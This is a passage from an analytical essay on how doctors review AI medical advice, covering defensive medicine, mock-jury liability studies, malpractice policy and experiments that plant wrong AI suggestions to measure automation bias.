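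Doctors also choose how to spend the extra minutes. They prescribed the older patients in the study no fewer risky drugs in longer visits, perhaps because they spent the time on something else. A reviewer with ten minutes for an AI-drafted treatment plan could similarly spend them polishing the wording and never open the laboratory results.

Doctors learn early that antibiotics do not cure colds, so the antibiotic studies cannot show how extra time affects a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to judge an output. In the arthritis example, a family doctor who does not know that poor kidney function limits the dose could spend twice as long on the plan and still sign it, perhaps with more confidence. A manager can test whether time is the problem by giving some reviewers twice as long as others to check outputs with the same seeded errors. If the extra time does not help them catch more errors,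 the reviewers need a dosing table, a specialist or a different job, and longer reviews will only be more expensive.

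## Fear of blame: defensive prescribing and mock-jury studies

Defensive medicine is care that a doctor orders, or avoids, mainly to reduce the risk of a complaint or lawsuit. A doctor may order a brain scan for an ordinary headache, or refuse to operate on high-risk patients. One form is defensive prescribing, such as giving an antibiotic for a cough that is almost certainly viral.

A gatekeeper who fears blame asks which choice would be easier to defend instead of whether the output is right. Good care is usually defensible, so both questions often lead to the same choice. They lead to different choices when one kind of mistake is easier to trace than the other. A patient whose doctor failed to treat pneumonia knows whom to blame. A patient who gets diarrhea from a needless antibiotic is unlikely to sue, and nobody can trace a resistant infection years later to a single prescription. A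 doctor worried about blame therefore has a reason to prescribe.

### How much fear changes practice

For *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment* (2005), Studdert, Mello and colleagues surveyed doctors in high-risk specialties in Pennsylvania, and 824 of them (65%) replied. Of these, 93% said they sometimes or often practiced at least one form of defensive medicine. Among those who described their most recent defensive act, 43% had used imaging that was not clinically necessary. But the survey took place during a crisis over the cost of malpractice insurance, when doctors had a political interest in showing that lawsuits distort care.

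Changes in malpractice law provide a better test. Texas, Georgia and South Carolina made emergency physicians much harder to sue by requiring patients to prove gross negligence. *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) compared about 3.9 million visits by Medicare patients in those states and their neighbors, before and after the change. Emergency physicians in the three states did not order fewer CT or MRI scans or admit fewer patients. Charges per visit fell by 3.6% in Georgia and did not fall measurably in the other two.

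Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity*, studied a more extreme case, in which active-duty US service members could not sue over negligent care at military hospitals, although their families could. They estimated the effect of this immunity using the closure of base hospitals, which moved patients into civilian care. They found suggestive evidence that the immunity reduced inpatient spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

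*Do doctors prescribe antibiotics out of fear of malpractice?* (Panthöfer, 2022) examined more than half a million US outpatient visits between 1993 and 2011. After a state capped compensation for pain and suffering, doctors were 6% less likely to prescribe an antibiotic, a small effect that would leave 94 of every 100 prescriptions in place. Hospital stays that antibiotics might have prevented did not rise, so the prescriptions doctors stopped writing were probably unnecessary.

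These results could mean that fear of lawsuits influences doctors less than they believe, or that changing the law does little to reduce the fear. *Physicians' Fears of Malpractice Lawsuits Are Not Assuaged by Tort Reforms* (Carrier, Reschovsky and colleagues, 2010) supports the second reading, because it found that doctors worried a good deal even in states where the objective risk was low. Insurance usually pays the damages anyway, and a cap on them does not spare a doctor the years of litigation or the harm to their reputation. The second reading fits the military study less well, because the estimated effect was modest even though those patients could not sue at all.

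### When an AI finds what a radiologist missed

Radiologists have particular reason to worry about AI because their scans stay on file and others can review them later. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases, in which 71.3% of radiology claims involved diagnostic errors, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals also keep a permanent record of what their AI flagged. A patient's lawyer can use that record to show the jury that the AI flagged something the doctor missed.

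Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how jurors might respond. Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) brought the work to wider attention, and Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the design. More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing something on a scan, which was a brain bleed that led to irreversible brain damage in one case and a lung cancer that led to the patient's death in the other.

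The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. Some heard nothing about it. Others learned that an AI had also missed the abnormality, or that it had found it, and some of these also learned how often the AI makes mistakes. For the brain bleed, the results included:

| What participants learned | Share who sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | just over 56% |
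| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, with its error rate | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided against the radiologist when the AI had found the cancer, again more than when the AI had missed it.

A radiologist who disagreed with a correct AI therefore fared much worse than one who agreed with a wrong AI. The study used two cases with five versions of each, so each version may have had only about 130 participants. That is enough to establish the gap between 50% and 72.9%, but not the one between 50% and 56%. So it is unclear whether an AI that makes the same mistake protects a radiologist at all.

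Bernstein suggests that people think of AI as magic that gets everything right. Jurors could also have a better reason for their verdicts. If an AI detected the bleed, that is some evidence that the bleed was visible. This evidence is weaker the more often the AI raises false alarms. If it flags half of all healthy scans, a flag is little evidence of what a careful radiologist should have seen. Jurors who know the error rate can take this into account, and Bettelheim reports that fewer jurors ruled against the doctor when they were told it.

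Disclosing the AI's error rate also helped radiologists who had made the same mistake as the AI. Mock jurors in these cases were told the false omission rate, which is the share of scans cleared by the AI that did contain a bleed. The share of verdicts against the radiologist then fell from a half to a third, perhaps because the bleed now seemed hard to find. Disclosing error rates may make juries more lenient in general without giving doctors much more reason to trust their own judgment over the AI's.

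### When a doctor accepts or rejects treatment advice

In an earlier experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked a representative sample of US adults to judge a doctor's treatment decision for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system in routine use at the hospital recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg). The doctor either accepted the recommendation or rejected it and gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient.

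Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The analysis covered 1,356 people. The researchers had excluded about a third of those who finished, mostly for failing comprehension checks, but including them did not change the conclusions.

Legal scholars had predicted that malpractice law, which favors standard care, would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also holds outside the United States. They repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than juries.

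Arranging the average ratings by the dose the patient received separates the effect of the AI's advice from that of the treatment:

| | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, later study | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
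| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

In the 2020 experiment, the AI's agreement raised the doctor's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. Participants therefore gave more weight to agreement with the AI than to use of the standard dose.

The later US sample showed the same pattern, but the AI's agreement made a difference of only 0.42 points, about a third as much. Tacconelli and colleagues call this a successful replication, which is a fair description of the pattern. The smaller effect doesn't show that attitudes have changed, because the two studies recruited people through different survey companies and the later one excluded nearly half of its US participants. Still, anyone who relies on the 2020 figures probably overestimates how much an AI's support protects a doctor.

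German doctors were the most forgiving judges overall. They penalized a colleague for giving a nonstandard dose against the AI's advice, but not measurably for giving a standard dose against it. This is some reassurance for a doctor who rejects an unusual recommendation and gives the standard dose. But the German doctors all worked at academic hospitals and may differ from court-appointed experts.

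The participants in these experiments read a short summary online, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts, see the doctor testify and deliberate together. A rating of 5 out of 7 is also not a verdict. The experiments begin with an injury that has already led to a lawsuit, so they don't measure how likely a doctor is to face one. Most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them, although Tobia and colleagues point out that lawyers negotiate settlements with the likely verdict in mind.

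### The safe choice for a doctor with doubts

Suppose an AI recommends one of two treatments, and either treatment, if wrong, would do the same harm and be equally likely to lead to a lawsuit. Suppose also, using the figures from the brain bleed case, that a doctor loses 73% of these lawsuits after overriding a correct AI and 50% after following a wrong one.

A doctor who is 55% sure that the AI is wrong should override it for the patient's sake. But overriding will be a mistake 45% of the time, and the doctor will lose 73% of the resulting lawsuits, so the overall risk of losing a lawsuit is about 33%. Following the AI will be a mistake 55% of the time, but the overall risk is about 28%. Approval is therefore safer for the doctor unless the doctor is at least about 59% sure that the AI is wrong.

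This is a fairly narrow range. A doctor who is 80% sure that the AI is wrong is legally safer overriding it, so the difference in blame matters mainly in close calls. But the range widens when a mistaken approval does little visible harm. If an AI flags a possible bleed and the doctor orders another scan, the patient is unlikely to sue even if the flag was false. If the doctor would lose only 5% of the time in such cases, rather than 50%, the doctor would have to be about 94% sure that the flag was false before dismissing it was legally safer.

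The thyroid nodule in Toro-Tobon's example is a case of this kind. So is the defensive medicine that worries Bernstein, who told Bettelheim that doctors may order follow-up scans and exams that raise costs and make patients anxious. An AI that raises many false alarms could therefore lead doctors to approve many unnecessary tests.

In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Alexander Stremitzer, who worked on both chemotherapy experiments, advises doctors to accept standard AI advice unless they have a strong intuition that it is wrong. When the advice is nonstandard, he suggests they use their best judgment but accept it when in doubt. The first experiment supported his advice on nonstandard recommendations, since participants rated accepting one 0.54 points higher than rejecting it. In the later US sample, the difference was 0.13 points and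 not statistically significant.

The law could reward doctors for checking an AI's results rather than for agreeing with them. Bettelheim reports that Bernstein's group also found that prospective jurors could be less likely to hold a doctor liable if the doctor had double-checked the AI's results. If real juries respond similarly, doctors who can prove they checked have some protection whether they accept or reject the result. But jurors may find it hard to tell a careful check from a quick one, and even a quick check takes time.

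### When doctors fear the AI's mistakes

If juries instead punished doctors more for following a wrong AI than for overriding a correct one, doctors would have an incentive to override. With the 73% and 50% figures swapped, a doctor would be legally safer overriding any recommendation that seemed more than 41% likely to be wrong. This would include some recommendations that were probably right, so a reviewer who looked strict would be making the AI's output worse.

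A doctor could also avoid the AI altogether. In the Pennsylvania survey, 42% of the specialists said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up risky procedures or avoiding patients who seemed likely to sue. The brain bleed results give radiologists a similar reason to avoid AI, because missing a bleed looks worse when the AI caught it.

But this counts only the scans that the radiologist still gets wrong. Suppose a radiologist would miss 100 bleeds without AI, and taking the AI's flags seriously cuts that to 50. If every miss led to a lawsuit, the radiologist would lose 56 lawsuits without AI (56% of 100) and about 37 with it (73% of 50). A radiologist who takes flags seriously would therefore be safer with the AI, even though jurors judge each miss more harshly.

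There is little evidence of how doctors actually respond. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* reports interviews about a system that prioritizes chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service. Before the radiologists used the software, their main legal and ethical concern was liability. Some were slightly wary of disagreeing with it at first, but they soon became comfortable overriding it because, they said, they could see the patient's history and earlier images, while the software analyzed each X-ray in isolation. This suggests that reviewers with better information than the AI can lose their fear of overriding it. However, the evidence comes from a few radiologists describing their own behavior, in a system where the hospital normally pays negligence claims. The interviews also cannot show whether the radiologists overrode the software in the right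 cases.

### Who should answer for the harm

According to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), malpractice law in the United States currently assigns negligence to physicians in general, even when AI is involved, while vendors have limited exposure and hospitals may share the risk in some cases. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The tool's developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

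The Federation of State Medical Boards also places responsibility on the physician in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), reasoning that AI is a tool like any other and that a doctor who chooses to use it is responsible for responding properly to its recommendations. A doctor who follows the AI should be prepared to give a rationale. Following it without one may fall below the standard of care, "no matter how positive the outcome may be." A doctor who departs from its advice should document the reasons and be ready to defend them if the patient does badly.

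This policy forbids nominal approval, but in practice it may make approving easier than refusing. A doctor who agrees with an AI-written plan only needs to have a rationale available, and the plan usually comes with one. A doctor who disagrees has to write down the reasons at the time, which makes refusing harder. The policy also expects doctors to offer a reasonable interpretation of how even a "black box" system, whose workings are too complex for people to understand, reached its recommendation. Such an interpretation seems unlikely to be more than a guess.

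Critics see a moral crumple zone in such arrangements. Elish's phrase compares the human to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, except that here the human protects the technology and the organizations behind it. The brain bleed experiment gives the idea some support, because half of the participants still sided against the radiologist when the AI had made the same mistake. But participants judged only the radiologist, so the result does not show how they would have divided the blame. Closer evidence comes from Johns Hopkins researchers, quoted by Bettelheim, who found that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. They argued that people see the human operator as in control, so responsibility "unduly shifts" to that person.

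Whether the shift is undue depends on how much control the doctor has. A radiologist can look at the scan, and it is reasonable to blame one who doesn't. The objection is stronger when the reviewer could not have found the error. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, gives the example of an AI that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, which the physician may be unable to verify. In the arthritis case, it is more reasonable to blame a doctor who could have opened the kidney test than one whose system never displayed it.

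The AMA took a different approach from the medical boards in 2026. Its liability framework, described in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026), divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. It also targets indemnification clauses in contracts, which determine who pays when a vendor's product causes harm. In November the group called for federal and state laws to protect physicians who use AI products as intended. Bettelheim reports that it also wants hospitals, insurers and technology vendors to be responsible when a product they require doctors to use causes a harmful error. AI companies would have to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

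This would give developers a stronger reason to prevent errors, and they are often better placed to do so than a doctor with four minutes per patient. But it would also reduce the doctor's loss from a wrong approval. In the earlier example, a five-minute check saved the doctor an expected 5.7 minutes when the doctor lost 600 minutes to a wrong plan. If legal protection halved that loss, the check would save only 2.7 minutes, less than the five minutes it takes, so it would no longer be worthwhile for the doctor. A law could avoid this by protecting only doctors who had made a reasonable check, though courts would then have to decide what counts as one.

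The AMA's position on liability is also hard to reconcile with its insistence that doctors stay in charge. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, quotes the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, as saying that "physicians have to be in the loop." If a doctor's judgment is essential to safety, it is difficult to argue that the doctor should rarely answer for it. The two claims are compatible only if a doctor's responsibility depends on what the doctor was able to check.

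Others would remove the doctor from some decisions. Owens describes an opinion article in the medical journal *JAMA*, co-written by the former White House adviser Zeke Emanuel, which argues that keeping humans in the loop may worsen care as AI surpasses them. The Cicero Institute, a policy group, has written a model state law that would license companies to diagnose and treat patients through AI without a human supervising each case, so no doctor would have to sign for the system's decisions. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa. Under the latest version, a patient who relied on such a service would have a provider–patient relationship with it, which is normally the basis for a doctor's duty of care.

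## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong AI advice

How much blame a doctor deserves for an AI's mistake depends partly on how likely a careful doctor was to catch it. Researchers can measure that likelihood by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

### Radiologists and a supposed AI

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

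| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures allow a rough scrutiny score. Radiologists who gave a wrong rating despite a correct suggestion had rejected a correct output, so the inexperienced group's false-rejection rate was about 0.20. Its detection rate was also about 0.20, counting only the wrong suggestions that radiologists replaced with the correct rating. Its score was therefore about 0, compared with 0.06 for the moderately experienced group and 0.28 for the very experienced group. The true scores may be somewhat higher, because radiologists could also reject a wrong suggestion and choose a different wrong rating.

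The inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow suggestions that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was. In a clinic, this would lead to unnecessary follow-up tests.

Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not compare these results with reading without AI, so the 80% cannot be treated as radiologists' accuracy on their own, or the drop to the lower figures as the harm done by the AI. If an inexperienced radiologist would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly alone, then correct suggestions added 20 percentage points and wrong ones took away 40.

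In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. In scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. The false alarms clearly swayed the inexperienced readers, but with so few readers, one or two unusually independent experts could account for the difference between the groups.

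An AI can also mislead by failing to flag a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the share of cancers that the median reader found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. The radiologists also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, which suggests that many searched less thoroughly rather than noticing the cancer and deferring to the AI.

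### Errors planted in a chatbot's diagnoses

A chatbot that gives reasons for its diagnosis gives a doctor more to check than a bare rating does. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2026) reports a trial that tested whether trained doctors would notice when those reasons were wrong. The 44 participants, all registered physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

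Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model) as well as conventional resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. Three physicians who did not know which group a doctor belonged to scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

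| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (95% CI −8.3 to −19.7) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (95% CI −10.0 to −26.6) |

The 76.1% is an average over all six cases, including the three with sound advice, so it doesn't mean that the doctors caught about three-quarters of the errors. If they did as well on those three cases as the other group did, they gave the correct leading diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. Their score on the cases with errors would then be about 29 points below the other group's, twice the difference between the averages.

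Even the 62% doesn't measure how often doctors detected the error, because a doctor could spot it and still choose the wrong diagnosis, or choose the right one without noticing the error. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If those who didn't consult it were right 90.5% of the time on these cases too, those who did were right only about 49% of the time.

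The trial shows that 20 hours of training is not enough to protect doctors from an AI's errors. Both groups had the training, so the trial doesn't show whether it helps. As in the mammography experiment, no group worked without AI, so part of the difference between the groups may come from losing good advice rather than receiving bad advice. The team has also tested a warning signal, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

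### Making the same mistake independently

A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI may be deferring to it or may have made the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) offers a good way to distinguish the two. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. An AI assistant listened in and suggested possible diagnoses, which the doctor could see in some consultations but not in others.

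When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8% if not. So more than two-thirds of the agreement would probably have occurred anyway. The remaining 17 points may reflect deference, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the adjusted odds ratio could plausibly be from 0.9 to 5.2.

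This matters for audits that count how often reviewers at a checkpoint approve wrong outputs. If a reviewer and an AI tend to misread the same cases, making the reviewer more independent will not help, but a reviewer with different knowledge or additional test results might.

The assistant also helped the doctors, who included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant. The comparison favors the AI because the doctors had no reference materials in either condition. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

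### Approving drafted messages

In most of these experiments doctors make a diagnosis, whereas at a checkpoint they approve something already written. A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues is closer to a checkpoint. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the simulation, in which 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

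On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Their detection rate of about 0.33 was close to the 0.35 for students who received wrong directives in Skitka's flight experiment, although the physicians were working in their own field. Each of the four faulty drafts was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, so none of the errors was easy to spot. Only one physician addressed all four.

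Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use. These physicians had just sent most of the system's mistakes to patients, but they would have reassured an organization that asked them whether the system was working well.

Reviewing the drafts was still better than sending them automatically, provided the physicians did not add mistakes to the 14 correct ones. But a doctor who reviewed 50 drafts a day, 2% of them wrong, and caught a third of the wrong ones would stop about one every three days and send the other two.

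### When patients' results contradict the AI

Reviewers might do better if they could see how their decisions turned out. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* with physicians recruited online. They asked the physicians to imagine treating an invented disease with an unproven drug, and told them that an AI had classified each patient as highly or "lowly" sensitive to the drug. Each physician saw 60 patients one at a time, decided whether to treat each one, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

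The AI's labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, regardless of their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

| | Labeled highly sensitive | Labeled lowly sensitive | Correct rating |
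|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

In the first experiment, acting on the labels produced evidence that seemed to support them. Physicians treated fewer of the patients labeled "lowly sensitive", so fewer of those patients recovered (about 48%, compared with 65% of the other patients, as estimated from the averages). To see that the labels were wrong, a physician had to leave out untreated patients and compare the treated patients in each group. A clinic that follows a flawed AI and then looks at the clinic's overall results could be misled in the same way.

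This cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap between the ratings was just as wide in the second experiment, where 70% of both groups recovered. Physicians in that experiment left about 19 of the 30 patients labeled as having low sensitivity untreated, and would have seen about 13 of them recover without the drug. They still rated the drug moderately effective.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, could have assumed that someone had validated the AI, and were trained to follow established protocols unless they had a strong reason not to. Sixty patients may have seemed too few to overturn a classification based on thousands. These reasons justify treating patients according to the label better than they justify the ratings, which were supposed to describe how well the drug worked.

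In the first experiment, the physicians also rated the AI's reliability, but their ratings did not predict how closely they followed its advice. Asking reviewers how much they trust a system may therefore be a poor way to find those who rely on it too much.

### What explanations do

In their maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that an explanation helps when it makes an answer easier to check. A chatbot's explanation of a diagnosis often only gives arguments for it, which can be persuasive even when the diagnosis is wrong.

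Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to receive correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, the students answered 25 multiple-choice questions based on the US medical licensing exam. Students given misleading explanations were less accurate than those given none, and were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. Because this trial had a group without AI, it shows more clearly than Qazi's that wrong advice itself does harm, although the participants were beginners with little knowledge to test an explanation against.

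A larger study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, compared people with different levels of expertise. Nearly 800 participants, from lay people to primary care physicians, judged images of skin conditions with AI help, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

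DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was right, written explanations improved lay people's accuracy by 13.4%, more than the other kinds of help did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and by 14.6% with the answer alone. If these are percentage points, an AI with written explanations helps lay people on balance only when it is right more than about 61% of the time. The explanations also tended to make people more confident, whether or not the AI was right.

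Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, even when it gave a convincing rationale. Overall, the AI's answer alone improved their accuracy by 25.8%, and an answer with a written explanation improved it by 17.7%, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The explanations did make physicians' confidence better match whether they were right, which could help reviewers decide which outputs need a second look.

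The contrast between doctors and lay people is hard to interpret because the two groups did different tasks. Zewe explains in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people only had to decide whether a mole was cancerous, whereas clinicians had the harder job of listing the diseases that an image might show. Medical students are a better comparison because they did the same task as the physicians, and they were more likely to defer to wrong advice. Physicians also deferred, and they did so more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own, especially if it came with a written explanation.

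Orson Xu, who led the study, suggests that experts test an explanation against what they already know, while novices treat it as evidence. If so, doctors' resistance to wrong advice may not extend beyond their own field. The family doctor reviewing a rheumatoid arthritis plan has a medical degree but may be closer to a student in what they know about the drug.

Doctors can look up citations, so these might seem safer than explanations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model's answer. They also judged whether each source the model cited supported what the model had written.

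| | Adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a correct first answer despite wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No supporting citation | 34% | 92% |
| Supporting citation | 77% | 35% |

The scrutiny score can be adapted to these disagreements by using the second column as the detection rate and the share of correct advice that physicians rejected as the false-rejection rate. The score is 0.26 without a supporting citation and 0.12 with one. Physicians therefore accepted more of the model's advice, right or wrong, when it had a supporting citation, and they were no better at telling right advice from wrong. However, the physicians themselves judged which sources were supportive, and someone already inclined to accept an answer may have read its sources generously.

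### When deferring is the better policy

In the citation study, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with the model, and changes that corrected a wrong answer outnumbered changes that made a right answer wrong by nearly five to one. A doctor who uses the model will sometimes follow it into a mistake, but will still be right more often than one working alone.

A serious objection to reading all these results as failures is that following an AI is unreasonable only if the doctor has something better to go on. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compares MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents debate a case, with physicians who could consult reference materials. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians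 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

If a physician's errors on the hard cases are independent of the system's, the system is right and the physician wrong in 53% of those cases (0.83 × 0.64), and the reverse is true in 6% (0.17 × 0.36). So when exactly one of them is right, it is the system about nine times in ten, and about eight times in ten in the emergency cases. A physician who knew only these averages would do best to defer to the system every time.

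In the mammography experiment, 12 of the last 40 AI suggestions were wrong, so a radiologist who copied every suggestion would have rated 70% of those mammograms correctly. Based on the published rates, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of the same 40 correctly, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%. Only the very experienced group did as well as copying every suggestion would have. In Qazi's trial, copying the recommendations would have given the right leading diagnosis in about half of the cases, but the doctors gave it in 76%.

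Reviewers can lower total accuracy even when they catch many errors. Suppose a reviewer catches half of an AI's wrong diagnoses and replaces 36% of those with the correct one, the physicians' success rate on Microsoft's hard cases. The reviewer also mistakenly overrules 5% of the AI's correct diagnoses. For every 1,000 cases:

| AI's accuracy | Wrong diagnoses corrected | Right diagnoses spoiled | Correct after review |
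|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72 | 30 | 642 |
| 83% | 31 | 42 | 819 |
| 94% | 11 | 47 | 904 |

The reviewer's scrutiny score is 0.45 in every row, so this is not a nominal checkpoint. The review helps when the AI is mediocre and does harm when it is good, because there are fewer errors left to fix and more right answers to spoil. In general, overrides lower accuracy when

(1 − a) × D × k < a × F

where a is the AI's accuracy, D the detection rate, k the chance that the reviewer's replacement is correct, and F the false-rejection rate. At an accuracy of 83%, this reviewer would have to overrule fewer than 3.7% of the right diagnoses to do any good.

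Doctors who doubt a diagnosis do much less damage if they send the case to a specialist or order another test instead of replacing the diagnosis themselves, because a mistaken rejection then causes a delay rather than a wrong diagnosis. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, so a reviewer who lowers it slightly but catches the most dangerous errors may still be worth having.

Average accuracy is also a poor guide when the doctor knows something the AI does not. If the arthritis plan ignores a kidney test the doctor has just read, the AI's success on other patients is no reason to sign it. Zewe reports that in the *Nature Medicine* study, AI did better than people when a skin disease was subtle, while people did much better when symptoms were atypical or the image contained unrelated features. Ideally, a reviewer would defer to the AI in the first kind of case and check its output in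 the second.

Microsoft's figures should not be applied directly to clinics. The physicians were generalists (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*), and a specialist in the relevant disease would probably have done better. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes and that a hospital study is planned. But the argument for deferring to the AI requires only that it be more accurate than the person reviewing it, which is now true for many tasks and reviewers.

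Experiments that give only wrong advice cannot detect whether people ignore good advice. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading advice reduced accuracy from 51.0% to 43.9% among professionals doing a dermatology task, and from 51.2% to 34.0% among non-experts judging art. The professionals kept a correct answer despite wrong advice about 85% of the time, but when they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 10% of the time. They tended to keep their answers whether right or wrong, and their scrutiny score, on the same adapted measure as before, is about −0.05, which is no better than flipping a coin to tell good advice from bad.

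### How planted errors differ from real ones

Errors were more common in these experiments than in any system people would want to use, affecting 22% of the drafted messages, 30% of the later mammograms and half of the vignettes in one arm of Qazi's trial. The average losses therefore overstate the harm wrong advice would do in ordinary use. If a planted error lowered the chance of a correct leading diagnosis by about 29 percentage points, and real errors affected 5% of cases, the average loss would be about 1.4 points, which correct advice in the other 95% could easily offset.

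The detection rates may overstate how often clinicians catch errors in practice, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. A doctor who finds a mistake in the third draft will read the fourth carefully. But frequent errors do not guarantee detection. In the heart-sound trial that Neely describes, physicians did not reliably override an AI that was always wrong.

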